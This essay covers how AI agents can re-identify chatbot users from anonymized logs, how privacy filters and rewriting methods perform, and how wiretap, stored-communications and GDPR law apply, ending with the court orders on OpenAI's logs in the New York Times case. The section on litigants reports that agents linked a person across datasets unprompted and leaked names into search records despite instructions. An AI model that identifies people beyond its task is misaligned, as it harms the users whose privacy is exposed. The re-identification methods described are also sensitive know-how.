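To measure accuracy, researchers need to know who the people are. Lermen and colleagues collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarized each user's posts, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an AI agent. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user. People who link their real names to their accounts probably reveal more than people who want to stay anonymous, so the agent should identify a smaller share of anonymous users.

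The researchers also split the histories of 5,000 Reddit users in two by date and tried to match the halves among 10,000 candidates. Their best method matched a third of the users, and 99% of its matches were correct. They calculated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, simpler versions of the method would find about 9% of those people, with 90% of the matches correct.

That last claim needs more evidence. It depends on the method almost never proposing a match for someone who has none, and the researchers tested only 5,000 such people. The method made no mistakes on them, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.06%. At that rate, wrong matches would outnumber right ones by more than 60 to one.

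Wen and Li used a model to generate an interview for each of 822 real people, based on public information about them. The five best set-ups correctly named 47% to 48% of the people. Two of those used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so an AI company can't stop this by making its own model refuse. Three open-weight models also named 15% to 28% of the people without searching the web, using what they had learned in training.

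These 822 people had all described themselves publicly on Reddit, and many were journalists, filmmakers or company founders. Even among them, the risk varied widely by occupation. On average, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors, perhaps because a professor's research topics are more distinctive than an actor's role in a large cast.

An attacker can also harm someone by wrongly naming them as the author of a text. Sometimes the right name appeared in the search results but the model gave a different answer, and in 82% of those cases it named a specific wrong person. If the conversation was about a crime or an affair, that person could get the blame.

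### Tests on real chatbot logs

Chatbot conversations may contain fewer identifying details than interviews about people's work, since a user may ask only for a recipe. Ko and colleagues started with 1,916 real ChatGPT conversations from a group of no more than 12 people and chose 30 for their private content. They masked names, email addresses and file paths, then tested whether an agent could identify the users. The agent named one person, and the researchers could confirm the match because they knew who was in the group. For most of the other conversations, the agent could only narrow the search to a broad set of people.

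*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of whether an AI company could recognise its own customers. In the scenario, customers switch to a service that passes their prompts to the company without their names. The company still has their earlier chats, so it can compare the new prompts with them. The researchers used public collections of general chatbot conversations (WildChat) and programmers' sessions with coding agents (SWE-Chat).

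| | WildChat | SWE-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Known users in the tests | About 500 to 1,500 | About 30 |
| Known users correctly linked to at least one nameless chat | Up to about 10% | About 50% to 75% |
| Random guessing | 1% or less | 5% or less |
| Unknown users wrongly linked to a customer | 10% | 10% |

The programmers may have been easier to recognise because each had about four times as many conversations, and perhaps because they kept returning to the same projects. But there were only about 30 programmers.

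For ordinary chats, false links matter as much as true ones. Suppose 10,000 people use the anonymous service and the company already knows 1,000 of them. At the WildChat rates, it would correctly link about 100 people and wrongly link about 900 strangers to its customers. The company could use such links to select advertisements, but banning anyone because of them would be reckless.

People were harder to recognise from older records, and adding more history to recent chats did not reliably help identify them. Keeping only recent conversations would therefore not prevent this kind of linking.

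### What people tell chatbots

People would want to hide more than their names and phone numbers. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, read WildChat conversations and found many sensitive details that standard detection tools don't look for. Some people pasted in private emails and text messages, often about work or money, to get help with a reply. Others revealed drug use when they asked how to do something, or sexual preferences when they asked for a story.

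A pasted email also exposes the person who wrote it, who never agreed to have it stored. People sometimes publish what a chatbot writes for them, and a web search for a sentence from the log could then lead to the author. Li mentions earlier research that linked ChatGPT logs to published articles containing machine-written text.

WildChat's creators tried to remove personal information automatically. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that later studies still found sensitive data in the collection, and that the creators then removed more. WildChat's users include more heavy users than a random sample would. They also saw a notice that their conversations might be published, which may have led some to hold back, so people could be revealing even more in chats they believe are private.

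### What OpenAI's Privacy Filter finds and leaves in

OpenAI uses a version of its Privacy Filter to clean conversations before contractors read them. The public version looks for eight kinds of detail: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version found 98% of the personal information in its main test, and that 94% of what it marked was correct.

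If a conversation contains 20 identifying details and each has an independent 2% chance of being left in, the chance that at least one remains is about one in three.

The filter also did much worse in OpenAI's stress tests, which used short, invented English examples. It relied heavily on phrases that label a detail, such as "my home phone number is".

| Type of detail | Found when it stood alone | Found when the text first said what it was |
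|---|---|---|
| Email address | 96% | 100% |
| Name | 89% | 99% |
| Password or key | 36% | 71% |
| Phone number | 32% | 92% |
| Date | 22% | 89% |
| Address | 21% | 41% |

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, independently tested the filter on 32 datasets and found that names and addresses were its weakest categories. The filter found 82% of the personal details in a set of invented medical questions but only 49% in English financial documents. For names, it scored 0.04 in Arabic script and 0.03 in Cyrillic, where 1 is perfect.

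Those last scores probably understate how well the filter works. The text came from news and encyclopaedias, where many names presumably belong to public figures, and OpenAI designed the filter to mask private people. In OpenAI's tests on invented personal data, the filter found 86% of details in Arabic and 89% in Russian. Neither test used real chats in these languages, which would be needed to settle the question. OpenAI says it uses a specially trained version internally, which may have lower error rates.

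Even a perfect filter would leave identifying details such as jobs and illnesses in the text, because they aren't among its eight categories. It would probably remove the name of the firefighter's city, which would help a lot because, at the same rates, a country of 60 million people would have about 120 firefighters with multiple sclerosis. But if the writer complained about the local football team, an agent could work out the city. De Bourcy and colleagues say that the filter doesn't guarantee anonymity.

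### Rewriting and summarising conversations

A company can have a model rewrite the text instead of masking particular words. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) compared several methods on 53 of the Anthropic interviews that an agent had already matched to a person or a small group. Three models then tried to identify the interviewees again. The study also measured how much useful content survived, by checking whether a reader could still connect facts about the interviewees with what the interviewees had said.

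| Treatment | Interviewees still identified, out of 53 | Useful content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and similar details with Microsoft's Presidio | 26 to 40 | 96% |
| One rewrite, with detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 97% |
| One rewrite, with brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87% |
| An earlier method that rewrites repeatedly | 10 to 12 | 66% |
| The researchers' method, AURA | 0 to 7 | 72% to 76% |
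| Random word changes under differential privacy, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

AURA did well because it first finds the details that could identify the particular person, then rewrites only the passages that contain them. Detailed instructions made the single rewrite less safe, probably because they also specified what to preserve.

The results are encouraging for companies that want to publish interviews, but less so for safety teams. A researcher studying AI at work may not mind if "a children's hospital in Leeds" becomes "a large public employer", but an investigator who suspects an attack on that hospital needs to know the target. The company could have reviewers start with the rewritten conversation and open the original only if they still had grounds for concern. This would protect most of the people flagged by mistake.

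Wen and Li replaced true details with plausible false ones. This cut the average identification rate from 75% to 34% on 143 interviews, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and named the person anyway. Replacing details would also be a bad idea for safety logs, because investigators would be reading false evidence.

Rewriting was much less effective in Pham and colleagues' test, where an attacker needed to recognise only one of a person's conversations. To protect someone with 50 chats, the rewriting has to work on all 50.

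Summaries of groups of conversations reveal less, but they can still leak private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) tested Clio, the Anthropic tool that sorts conversations by topic and describes each group. The attacker knew one of a person's symptoms and could plant fake conversations. One version of the attack recovered the disease of up to 71% of targets, about twice the rate for an attacker who couldn't see Clio's output. In another test, the attack extracted private information from 39% of the targeted chats. Requiring a minimum group size doesn't help much if most of the conversations in the group are fake. But the attacker must see the summaries, so the main risk comes from publishing them or showing them to many people.

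### An outsider with leaked or published logs

How much the risk of identification matters depends on who has the logs. A thief who steals a company's database may get email addresses along with the conversations, and so would not need to infer who wrote them. If the thief gets only the text, the experiments suggest that an AI agent could identify some of the writers for a few dollars each. Most conversations would be too dull or too vague to be worth the expense, but a blackmailer would need only a few that are both compromising and traceable to their writers.

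A shorter retention period would limit this damage but would not prevent the theft. In 2024, the news site Cybernews reported that the chatbot provider WotNot had left about 346,000 files in an open storage bucket, including identity documents, medical records and CVs. If a store of that size had built up evenly over two years, a 30-day limit would have reduced the number of exposed files to about 14,000. The actual reduction would depend on how old the files were.

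Deleting safety logs sooner does not protect conversations that people have made public. ShareChat, a collection that Pham and colleagues used as background data, contains more than 140,000 conversations that users shared themselves. A company could protect these users better by warning them clearly that strangers may read a shared chat, and by making shared links expire. AOL and Anthropic also deliberately released the searches and interviews, so shorter retention would have helped only if the companies had deleted the records before publishing them.

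The risk from a published collection also grows with time. Li points out that some of the scientists described papers that had not yet come out, and an agent may be able to match those interviews to the papers once they are published.

### A litigant with a de-identified set

A court can order a company to give de-identified conversations to its opponent in a lawsuit, as happened with 20 million ChatGPT logs. Lawyers and their experts often have no reason to care who the users are. They are also easier to control than thieves, since a judge knows who they are and can punish them.

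Analysts who use AI agents to study the logs might identify someone by accident. Ko and colleagues gave agents pairs of invented datasets, one anonymous and one with identities, and asked ordinary business questions about them. In 70% to 80% of cases, Claude 4.5 linked the one person who appeared in both datasets, although nobody had asked it to identify anyone. GPT-5 did so in 0% to 25% of cases. An instruction to protect privacy reduced the averages to 7% for Claude 4.5 and zero for GPT-5, with some loss of usefulness.

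Telling an agent not to identify people may keep a name out of its answer but not out of its records. When Wen and Li gave models this instruction, the models often withheld the name, but in 37% of those cases it had already appeared in their search results. A court could reduce this risk by requiring the parties to analyse the logs on computers without internet access. The agent then couldn't look people up online, though its model would still contain information about well-known people from training.

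### An employee who can see the account name

De-identification doesn't protect users from an employee who can see the account name next to the conversation. Access limits, such as requiring a second person's approval to open a log, matter more in this case. The company can also store names separately from conversations, so that a reviewer judging whether a chat is dangerous doesn't see who wrote it. The reviewer may still recognise a neighbour or former colleague from the details.

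Separating the two protects users less well against the company as a whole. OpenAI can keep a de-identified chat after the user deletes the original. Pham and colleagues' results suggest that a company could sometimes link such a chat back to its author by comparing it with others from the same account. There is no public evidence that OpenAI does this, but a promise not to try would be more useful if an outside auditor could check it.

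Safety teams need some link between conversations and accounts so they can ban the account when a conversation turns out to be dangerous. They could keep that link in a separate system that releases a name only after a reviewer has confirmed the danger, and that records who asked for it.

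## How the law ranks live interception and stored records

American law has traditionally made it harder for police to listen to a conversation live than to collect a record of it afterwards. Setting stricter limits on stored logs than on live screening would reverse that order, although courts in the US and the EU have given records more protection over the past 15 years or so. Most of these rules restrict governments or telecom companies, so they are only an indirect guide to what an AI company should do with its own logs.

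### Why a wiretap needs more than a warrant

In *Berger v. New York* (1967), the US Supreme Court objected that a wiretap amounts to "a series of intrusions" based on a single showing of probable cause. A traditional search, by contrast, is one limited intrusion. Kerr explains in *The Next Generation Communications Privacy Act* that officers tapping a live line could collect everything people said, while a search found only what somebody had stored.

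Congress followed this reasoning in the Wiretap Act of 1968. Police must be investigating a qualifying crime and show why ordinary methods won't work. They must also practise minimisation, or try to avoid intercepting irrelevant conversations. For example, an officer might stop listening when a suspect talks to his mother about her health. The rules are somewhat looser for text than for voice, because any federal felony qualifies for text interception.

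In 1986, Congress extended the Wiretap Act to computer data and passed the Stored Communications Act (SCA) to cover saved messages. Companies kept much less data then. *Senate Report 99-541* (1986) says providers often kept copies for about three months, and warns that the Constitution might not protect those copies.

| | Wiretap Act: live content | Stored Communications Act: saved content |
|---|---|---|
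| What police need | Probable cause, a qualifying crime and a reason why ordinary methods won't work | A warrant for content up to 180 days old; for older content, a subpoena or lesser court order can be enough if the user gets notice |
| Period covered | Up to 30 days, renewable | Everything in the account |
| Irrelevant material | Police must try to avoid it | No minimisation rule |
| The provider's own access | Lawful under specific exceptions | Lawful if the provider authorises it |

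The 180-day rule gives the oldest messages the least protection. Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, add that under some readings police don't need a warrant for content the user has already opened. That would be a strange rule for chatbots, since people normally read a reply as soon as it appears.

### What cheap storage changed

Kerr argued in 2014 that the two Acts' priorities are now backwards because stored records have become "the greater privacy threat". Storing a gigabyte cost about $85,000 in 1984 and five cents in 2011, so companies began to keep almost everything. A 30-day wiretap reveals 30 days of messages, while one request for a saved account can reveal years of them.

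Police behaviour fits this argument. In 2012, federal investigators obtained only three wiretap orders specifically for electronic communications. In the last six months of that year, state and federal investigators served 1,896 search warrants on Google. But as Kerr acknowledges, police also preferred stored records because the legal threshold was lower and because encryption had made live interception harder.

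Kerr's argument applies more strongly to AI logs the longer a company keeps them. If a user exchanges 20 messages a day with a chatbot, a 30-day wiretap would collect 600 messages, as would one copy of a 30-day safety log. A seven-day log would contain only 140, while a personal account with three years of saved chats would contain about 22,000. The argument therefore strongly supports protecting old personal accounts, but it doesn't show that a short log is worse than live monitoring.

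Kerr proposed requiring the same warrant for stored and live content and extending minimisation to stored records, but didn't propose stricter rules for stored content than for live content. For an AI company, minimisation would mean letting reviewers open only the flagged exchanges.

### Warshak, Carpenter and Chatrie

Courts have strengthened the protection of stored data without new legislation. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that police need a warrant for the contents of emails held by a provider, even where the SCA allows access without one. Investigators had obtained about 27,000 of a businessman's emails without a warrant. They had also asked the provider to save copies of his future emails, so the stored copies served much the same purpose as a wiretap.

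The court said that a provider's ability to read emails does not end a customer's expectation of privacy. But it added that the expectation might end if the provider announced an intention to "audit, inspect, and monitor" the emails. Telling users about safety monitoring is good practice for AI companies, but it could therefore give the police an argument for weaker protection.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court extended protection to records that phones create automatically. Police had obtained 127 days of a suspect's location data from phone companies with a court order that required less than probable cause. The government relied on the third-party doctrine, which says people lose their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a business. The Court refused to apply the doctrine to such revealing records and required a warrant. It thus protected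 stored location data before ruling on live collection. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026) notes that the Court expressly left open whether police need a warrant to collect the same data live.

*Carpenter* also offers the best constitutional support for the worry that stored records can be used to answer questions nobody has asked yet. The Court observed that location records let police retrace a person's past movements, and that companies collect them about everyone, including people not under suspicion. A month of chat logs likewise lets someone look back through the conversations of every user, whether or not that user is suspected of anything.

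The US Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (29 June 2026). Police looking for a bank robber had obtained location data from Google for phones near the scene. The Court held that police conduct a search even when they take a small part of a large database, rejecting the government's argument that a short period of data should not count. The Court's official summary compares the data to emails and documents, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable.

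That comparison should help chatbot users, but it doesn't settle whether their chat histories are protected. In May, before *Chatrie*, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) found that federal courts had apparently not yet decided whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in those histories. Lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* suggested that protection could be weaker when a chat passes through several agents and outside plug-ins, because more companies can see it.

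Courts are also slow. Police obtained the *Chatrie* warrant in 2019, seven years before the Court ruled.

### What a provider may do with its own traffic

The Fourth Amendment, on which these rulings rest, restricts the government. The Wiretap Act also restricts private companies, so live screening needs an exception. The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2021) contains two relevant exceptions. A provider may intercept messages when this is "a necessary incident to the rendition of his service" or to protecting its own rights or property. A party to a conversation may also intercept it, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong.

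The first exception suits an AI company's search for stolen API keys, because that search protects the company's service. It suits a search for a would-be poisoner less well, because that mainly protects strangers, whom the exception doesn't mention. The party exception covers both searches if a court accepts that someone who types to ChatGPT is communicating with OpenAI.

The Act also bars telephone companies from using "random monitoring" except for mechanical or quality checks. This limit covers voice services but not text. Congress evidently thought that a phone company shouldn't listen to random calls even when it has good reasons to protect its network, which is a useful precedent for anyone who wants to restrict live screening.

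The SCA is much more permissive about a provider's own searches. It makes unauthorised access to stored messages a crime, but the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2018) exempts conduct authorised "by the person or entity providing" the service. A company can therefore authorise its staff to search its logs without having to show that the search is necessary. Critics of log analysis want the reverse, with stricter limits on stored logs than on live screening.

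The SCA is stricter about what a provider may pass on. A provider may give the police content that it obtained "inadvertently" and that appears to concern a crime. A company that deliberately searches its logs for criminals would struggle to argue that it obtained the content inadvertently. It could still report emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury, under a separate exception.

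### Recent cases about AI that listens

Courts have begun to apply wiretap law to AI, mostly in cases about telephone calls. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, a patient objected that software from RingCentral, a telephone company, had listened to and analysed calls with a dental business. In January 2026, a federal court dismissed the claim under another exception, which covers interception by a provider "in the ordinary course of its business" (quoted in Holland & Knight, 2026). According to Covington's *Use of AI Call Center Without Consent Not a Federal Wiretap Violation* (2026), the court considered RingCentral's use of call data to refine its AI at least incidental to the service. The National Law Review reports that the case is continuing.

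By contrast, courts have let claims under California's wiretap law proceed in two early-stage decisions. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, customers' calls to restaurants went to an AI assistant run by an outside company. WilmerHale's *Year in Review* (2026) explains that the court let the claim proceed and distinguished between data used only to benefit the consumer and data the provider used for its own ends. In a 2026 case against Otter.ai, which makes software that transcribes meetings, a federal judge also refused to dismiss wiretapping claims. Dinzeo (2026), in *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law*, notes that similar claims are pending against ChatGPT and Grok.

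These rulings weaken the distinction between live and stored analysis, because how a company later uses a record may determine whether it was allowed to intercept the conversation. They matter most for chatbots that other businesses run on an AI company's model. Someone who writes to a clinic's chatbot is talking to the clinic, and may not know that an AI company is involved. If the AI company keeps the conversation for training, it looks more like an outsider acting for its own purposes. Safety analysis is harder to classify, since it protects the AI company, the clinic and the public.

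### Does the Stored Communications Act cover chatbots?

The SCA protects users of two kinds of service: electronic communication services, such as email, and remote computing services, which store or process data for customers. Chatbots did not exist when Congress wrote these definitions, but Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the definitions cover them. For over 20 years, courts have treated exchanges between a person and a website as electronic communications, even though only a computer is at the other end. A federal warrant application to OpenAI also cited the Act, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a template for emails.

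Kerr's 2014 article, by contrast, concluded that the Act probably did not protect search queries, because people don't send a query to Google in order to have it stored. The case for protecting chatbot conversations is stronger, since many users return to old conversations and ask the model to process documents. But a log that the company keeps only for safety looks more like Google's record of searches, because the user gets no storage service from it.

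Another difficulty is that the Act defines "electronic storage" as temporary copies made during transmission and copies kept "for purposes of backup protection". A 30-day abuse log doesn't obviously fit either description. If it fits neither, the user would have to rely on the rules for remote computing, which protect content that a provider holds solely to give the customer storage or processing.

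That word "solely" could cause problems for companies that analyse their logs. In a 2024 case about Snap and Meta, the California Court of Appeal held that the Act's limits did not apply to the companies because they could access and use customers' information for their own purposes. EFF and others urged California's Supreme Court to overrule the decision, arguing that users can reasonably expect confidentiality even from a provider that can access their messages.

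If courts applied the appeal court's reasoning to chatbots, users could lose some legal protection against outsiders when companies search their conversations for safety. This would be a reason to adopt systems in which customers hold the records. It would be a weaker reason to replace human readers with software, because the company would still be using the content for its own purposes.

### Europe's rulings on keeping everyone's records

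The EU's Court of Justice has been more suspicious of stored records, even when they leave out the contents of communications. A 2006 EU directive required telecom companies to keep data about who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court struck it down because it covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no link to crime, and set no adequate rules for who could see the data. The Court said that such retention could make people feel that their private lives were under constant surveillance.

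In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court ruled that member states could not require "general and indiscriminate retention" of this data to fight crime either. To fight serious crime, they could order retention targeted at particular people or places. A court or independent body would have to approve access first, except in urgent cases.

*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) compared several kinds of surveillance and is the most useful of the three for this dispute. The Court allowed a state to order general retention for a limited time if it faces a serious national security threat that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. French law also let software scan everyone's communications data for signs of terrorism. The Court accepted such scanning only under the same kind of threat and with independent review, and it required a person to check any flagged result before the authorities acted against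 the individual.

The Court treated live collection about particular people separately. It considered real-time access to location data more intrusive than later access because real-time access allows almost total monitoring of someone's movements. States could therefore use live collection only against people they had a valid reason to suspect of involvement in terrorism, and they normally needed approval in advance.

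EU case law does not consistently rank live interception above or below stored records. It treats live access to one person's location data as a more serious intrusion than stored access, but it requires an exceptional justification for both general retention and automated scanning of a whole population's data. An opponent of 30-day logs can cite the rulings against mass retention, but the ruling on automated scanning also counts against live classifiers.

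### A 30-day safety log under the GDPR

The GDPR, unlike the retention rulings, applies directly to companies' own decisions. It has applied since May 2018 and covers live screening as well as log analysis, because both process personal data. Several of its principles matter more once a company keeps a record.

The GDPR's purpose limitation rule requires companies to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids uses incompatible with them. If Anthropic tells users that it keeps logs to detect fraud and weapons-related misuse, it can probably search May's logs for a fraud scheme it discovers in June, because the purpose is the same. A vague purpose such as "improving our services" shouldn't satisfy the rule.

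The GDPR's storage limitation principle lets a company keep identifiable data "for no longer than is necessary" for its purpose. On this point the GDPR treats stored logs more strictly than live screening, because the company must justify how long it stores the data as well as why it analyzes it. It must also be able to show that it complies. The lack of published evidence that keeping logs for 30 days catches more attacks than keeping them for seven is therefore a potential legal problem as well as a gap in the policy debate. A company needs to have such evidence, though it may show it only to regulators.

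The company also needs a lawful basis. The likeliest is that the processing is necessary for its own or somebody else's "legitimate interests", which involves a test in three steps:

1. **Interest.** Preventing fraud and attacks almost certainly qualifies. In a 2024 opinion on AI models, Europe's data protection regulators gave improved threat detection as an example of a legitimate interest.
2. **Necessity.** The company must ask whether something less intrusive would reasonably work. OpenAI and Anthropic have now designed systems in which business customers hold the records, so a company will find it harder to argue that it needs its own readable copy of a bank's prompts. Personal accounts have no such alternative yet.
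3. **Balance.** The interest must outweigh the harm to users, including those who have done nothing wrong. Short retention, strict access rules and separate storage of names all help the company here.

The GDPR generally prohibits processing data about health, religion or sexual life unless a special exception applies, and legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, one sensitive item can trigger the prohibition. A month of chatbot conversations will contain many such items. A live classifier raises the same problem, because it has to process a message about somebody's illness to decide that it is harmless. How regulators will apply the rule to safety monitoring is unsettled.

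For business accounts, the GDPR usually treats the customer as the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the AI company as the processor, which follows the customer's instructions. If the AI company analyses the logs for its own safety purposes, it may become a controller for that analysis and need its own justification for it.

### Duties to keep records

Some newer laws push companies to keep more records. The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to record events automatically. Providers must keep the logs under their control for "at least six months", about six times as long as Anthropic's 30 days, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. But the logs must cover events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, so they needn't include the full text of every conversation. Most general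 chatbots also aren't high-risk systems. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems such as application-sorting software.

Another part of the Act already covers the most capable general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2025, their providers have had to "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Companies that sign the code of practice accompanying the Act keep their incident records for at least five years.

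California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Another California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports may not include users' personal information.

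US federal law requires a provider that reports child sexual abuse material to preserve the contents of its report for a year.

None of these laws requires a company to keep every user's conversations. They mostly require records of particular systems or incidents, and a company could satisfy the crisis-referral rule with a count of referrals. But reporting rules can give companies a reason to delete logs quickly. If the reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, a company that deletes its logs sooner may find fewer incidents to report. Regulators could reduce this incentive by requiring companies to test their detection systems, which would be less intrusive than requiring them to store everyone's chats.

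### When the company is a party to the conversation

The comparison with wiretapping has a basic weakness, because a telephone company carries other people's conversations, while an AI company's own system supplies half of the conversation. The law generally lets a participant remember what the other person said. The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* notes that the Act doesn't apply when the government seeks records from a party to the communication. EU rules on the confidentiality of communications probably don't cover an ordinary chatbot either, because they protect exchanges between people.

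Users still have a privacy interest, as a doctor's patients do. But wiretap law doesn't require a party to a conversation to keep it confidential, so a duty of confidentiality for AI companies would have to come from data protection law or a new statute.

The surveillance rulings would become much more relevant if a government ordered AI companies to keep and search their logs. A law requiring companies to keep every European's chats for 30 days would invite a challenge based on *Digital Rights Ireland*, and chats reveal more than the telephone records in that case. In the US, a private search can count as a government search if the government is sufficiently involved. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests by private railways, including tests that federal rules encouraged but did not require. A legislature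 that wants companies to detect more incidents would face less legal risk if it required them to report incidents but let them choose how to find them.

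## When courts and police obtain AI conversation logs

In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles to build ChatGPT. The judges have since ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, and to give the newspapers' lawyers 20 million others. Police and private litigants have also obtained chats, usually one person's at a time, and OpenAI sometimes reports users to the police without being asked. These cases help show how much protection people would get if companies deleted logs sooner or kept none.

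### The order to keep deleted chats

The Times and other newspapers wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, so in May 2024 they asked for its logs. In January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was deleting some of them. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything and asked instead whether it could set aside the chats that users wanted deleted, or anonymise them. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do this without a court order, and the newspapers had told Wang that it was deleting a significant number of conversations.

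Wang's *Order* (2025), a preservation order dated 13 May, directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". It applied even when users had asked for the data to be deleted or privacy laws required deletion. The order is two pages long and doesn't explain why the newspapers' needs outweighed those laws.

According to OpenAI, the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers using ZDR. People with personal accounts could therefore no longer delete their chats, though large businesses still could.

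In June, OpenAI argued in a filing to the district judge, Sidney Stein, that the order ignored users' decisions about their own privacy and that no evidence justified it (*The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*, 2025). Stein let the order stand. He thought it a "permissible inference" that some people would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

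That inference is a weak reason to keep everyone's deleted chats, since people also delete chats about their health or their marriage. In the newspapers' favour, a court can lift a preservation order later but can't recover a deleted conversation. Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that Wang made a similar point at a hearing in May, saying that the order was "not forever" and that nobody would make the data public.

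OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except that from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to nearly 90 website domains that the newspapers had listed. An American who deleted a conversation in July 2025 therefore could not be sure it was gone, even after the order ended.

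### Twenty million conversations

The second dispute concerned discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side must give the other relevant evidence. OpenAI stores old conversations in compressed form and said it had to decompress them all before it could search them, so the two sides agreed to work from a sample. The newspapers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and accepted 20 million.

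OpenAI expected to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. But in October 2025 the newspapers asked for all of it, and in November Wang agreed with them. Wang refused to reconsider in December, so OpenAI took the matter to Stein.

OpenAI (2025) made two main arguments. The first was that a record of somebody's debts or immigration status is still private after de-identification removes names and contact details. OpenAI added that Wang had protected the same kind of private information in the Times's own chat logs. The second was that the newspapers didn't need most of the sample. Their own expert estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations had any particular connection to their articles, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI offered to find these with search terms and by matching strings of words. It said the parties could use labels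 such as classifier outputs for the rest, without reading any text.

The newspapers' best reply draws on OpenAI's own defence of fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. OpenAI says that people mostly use ChatGPT for things that have nothing to do with copying news. Wang reasoned that conversations without any of the newspapers' text could be evidence for or against that defence. The newspapers need to see some ordinary conversations to test OpenAI's claim about what people usually do, and they have reason to distrust labels that OpenAI's software produced.

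But this doesn't show that the newspapers needed all 20 million conversations. For example, an expert who read a random 10,000 could usually estimate the share about news to within one percentage point. Rare kinds of conversation would need a larger sample, which automated searches could have provided. The court could have ordered both the expert's review and the searches without giving the newspapers every conversation.

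Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026, writing that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). That test is lenient, so the ruling doesn't mean Stein would have made the same choice. Stein added that OpenAI had cited no case requiring the court to choose the least burdensome option, according to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*.

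Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery* lists the three safeguards that satisfied the court: a sample of 20 million logs instead of billions, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order that limits who can see the data. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about wiretapped telephone calls. Judge Stein found that case different because ChatGPT users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, whereas the callers didn't know anyone was recording them.

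Stein's reasoning has been harder to defend since June 2026, when the Supreme Court in *Chatrie* compared location data stored with Google to emails and documents that users regard as their own. *Chatrie* limits police searches, though, so it doesn't cover a newspaper's request in a civil case.

OpenAI also made its case to the public in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), which said that people use ChatGPT to handle some of the most personal parts of their lives. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, told Bloomberg in *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data." This is a little unfair, because many people want to find their old chats again. But the newspapers could ask for the conversations only because OpenAI keeps them. It keeps tens of billions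 in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

### Eighty-eight million more

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains that the logs predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, so they could show what the model did without it. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, described the logs as "recently discovered" and anonymous. The two sides were to settle the privacy terms afterwards in a confidential meeting.

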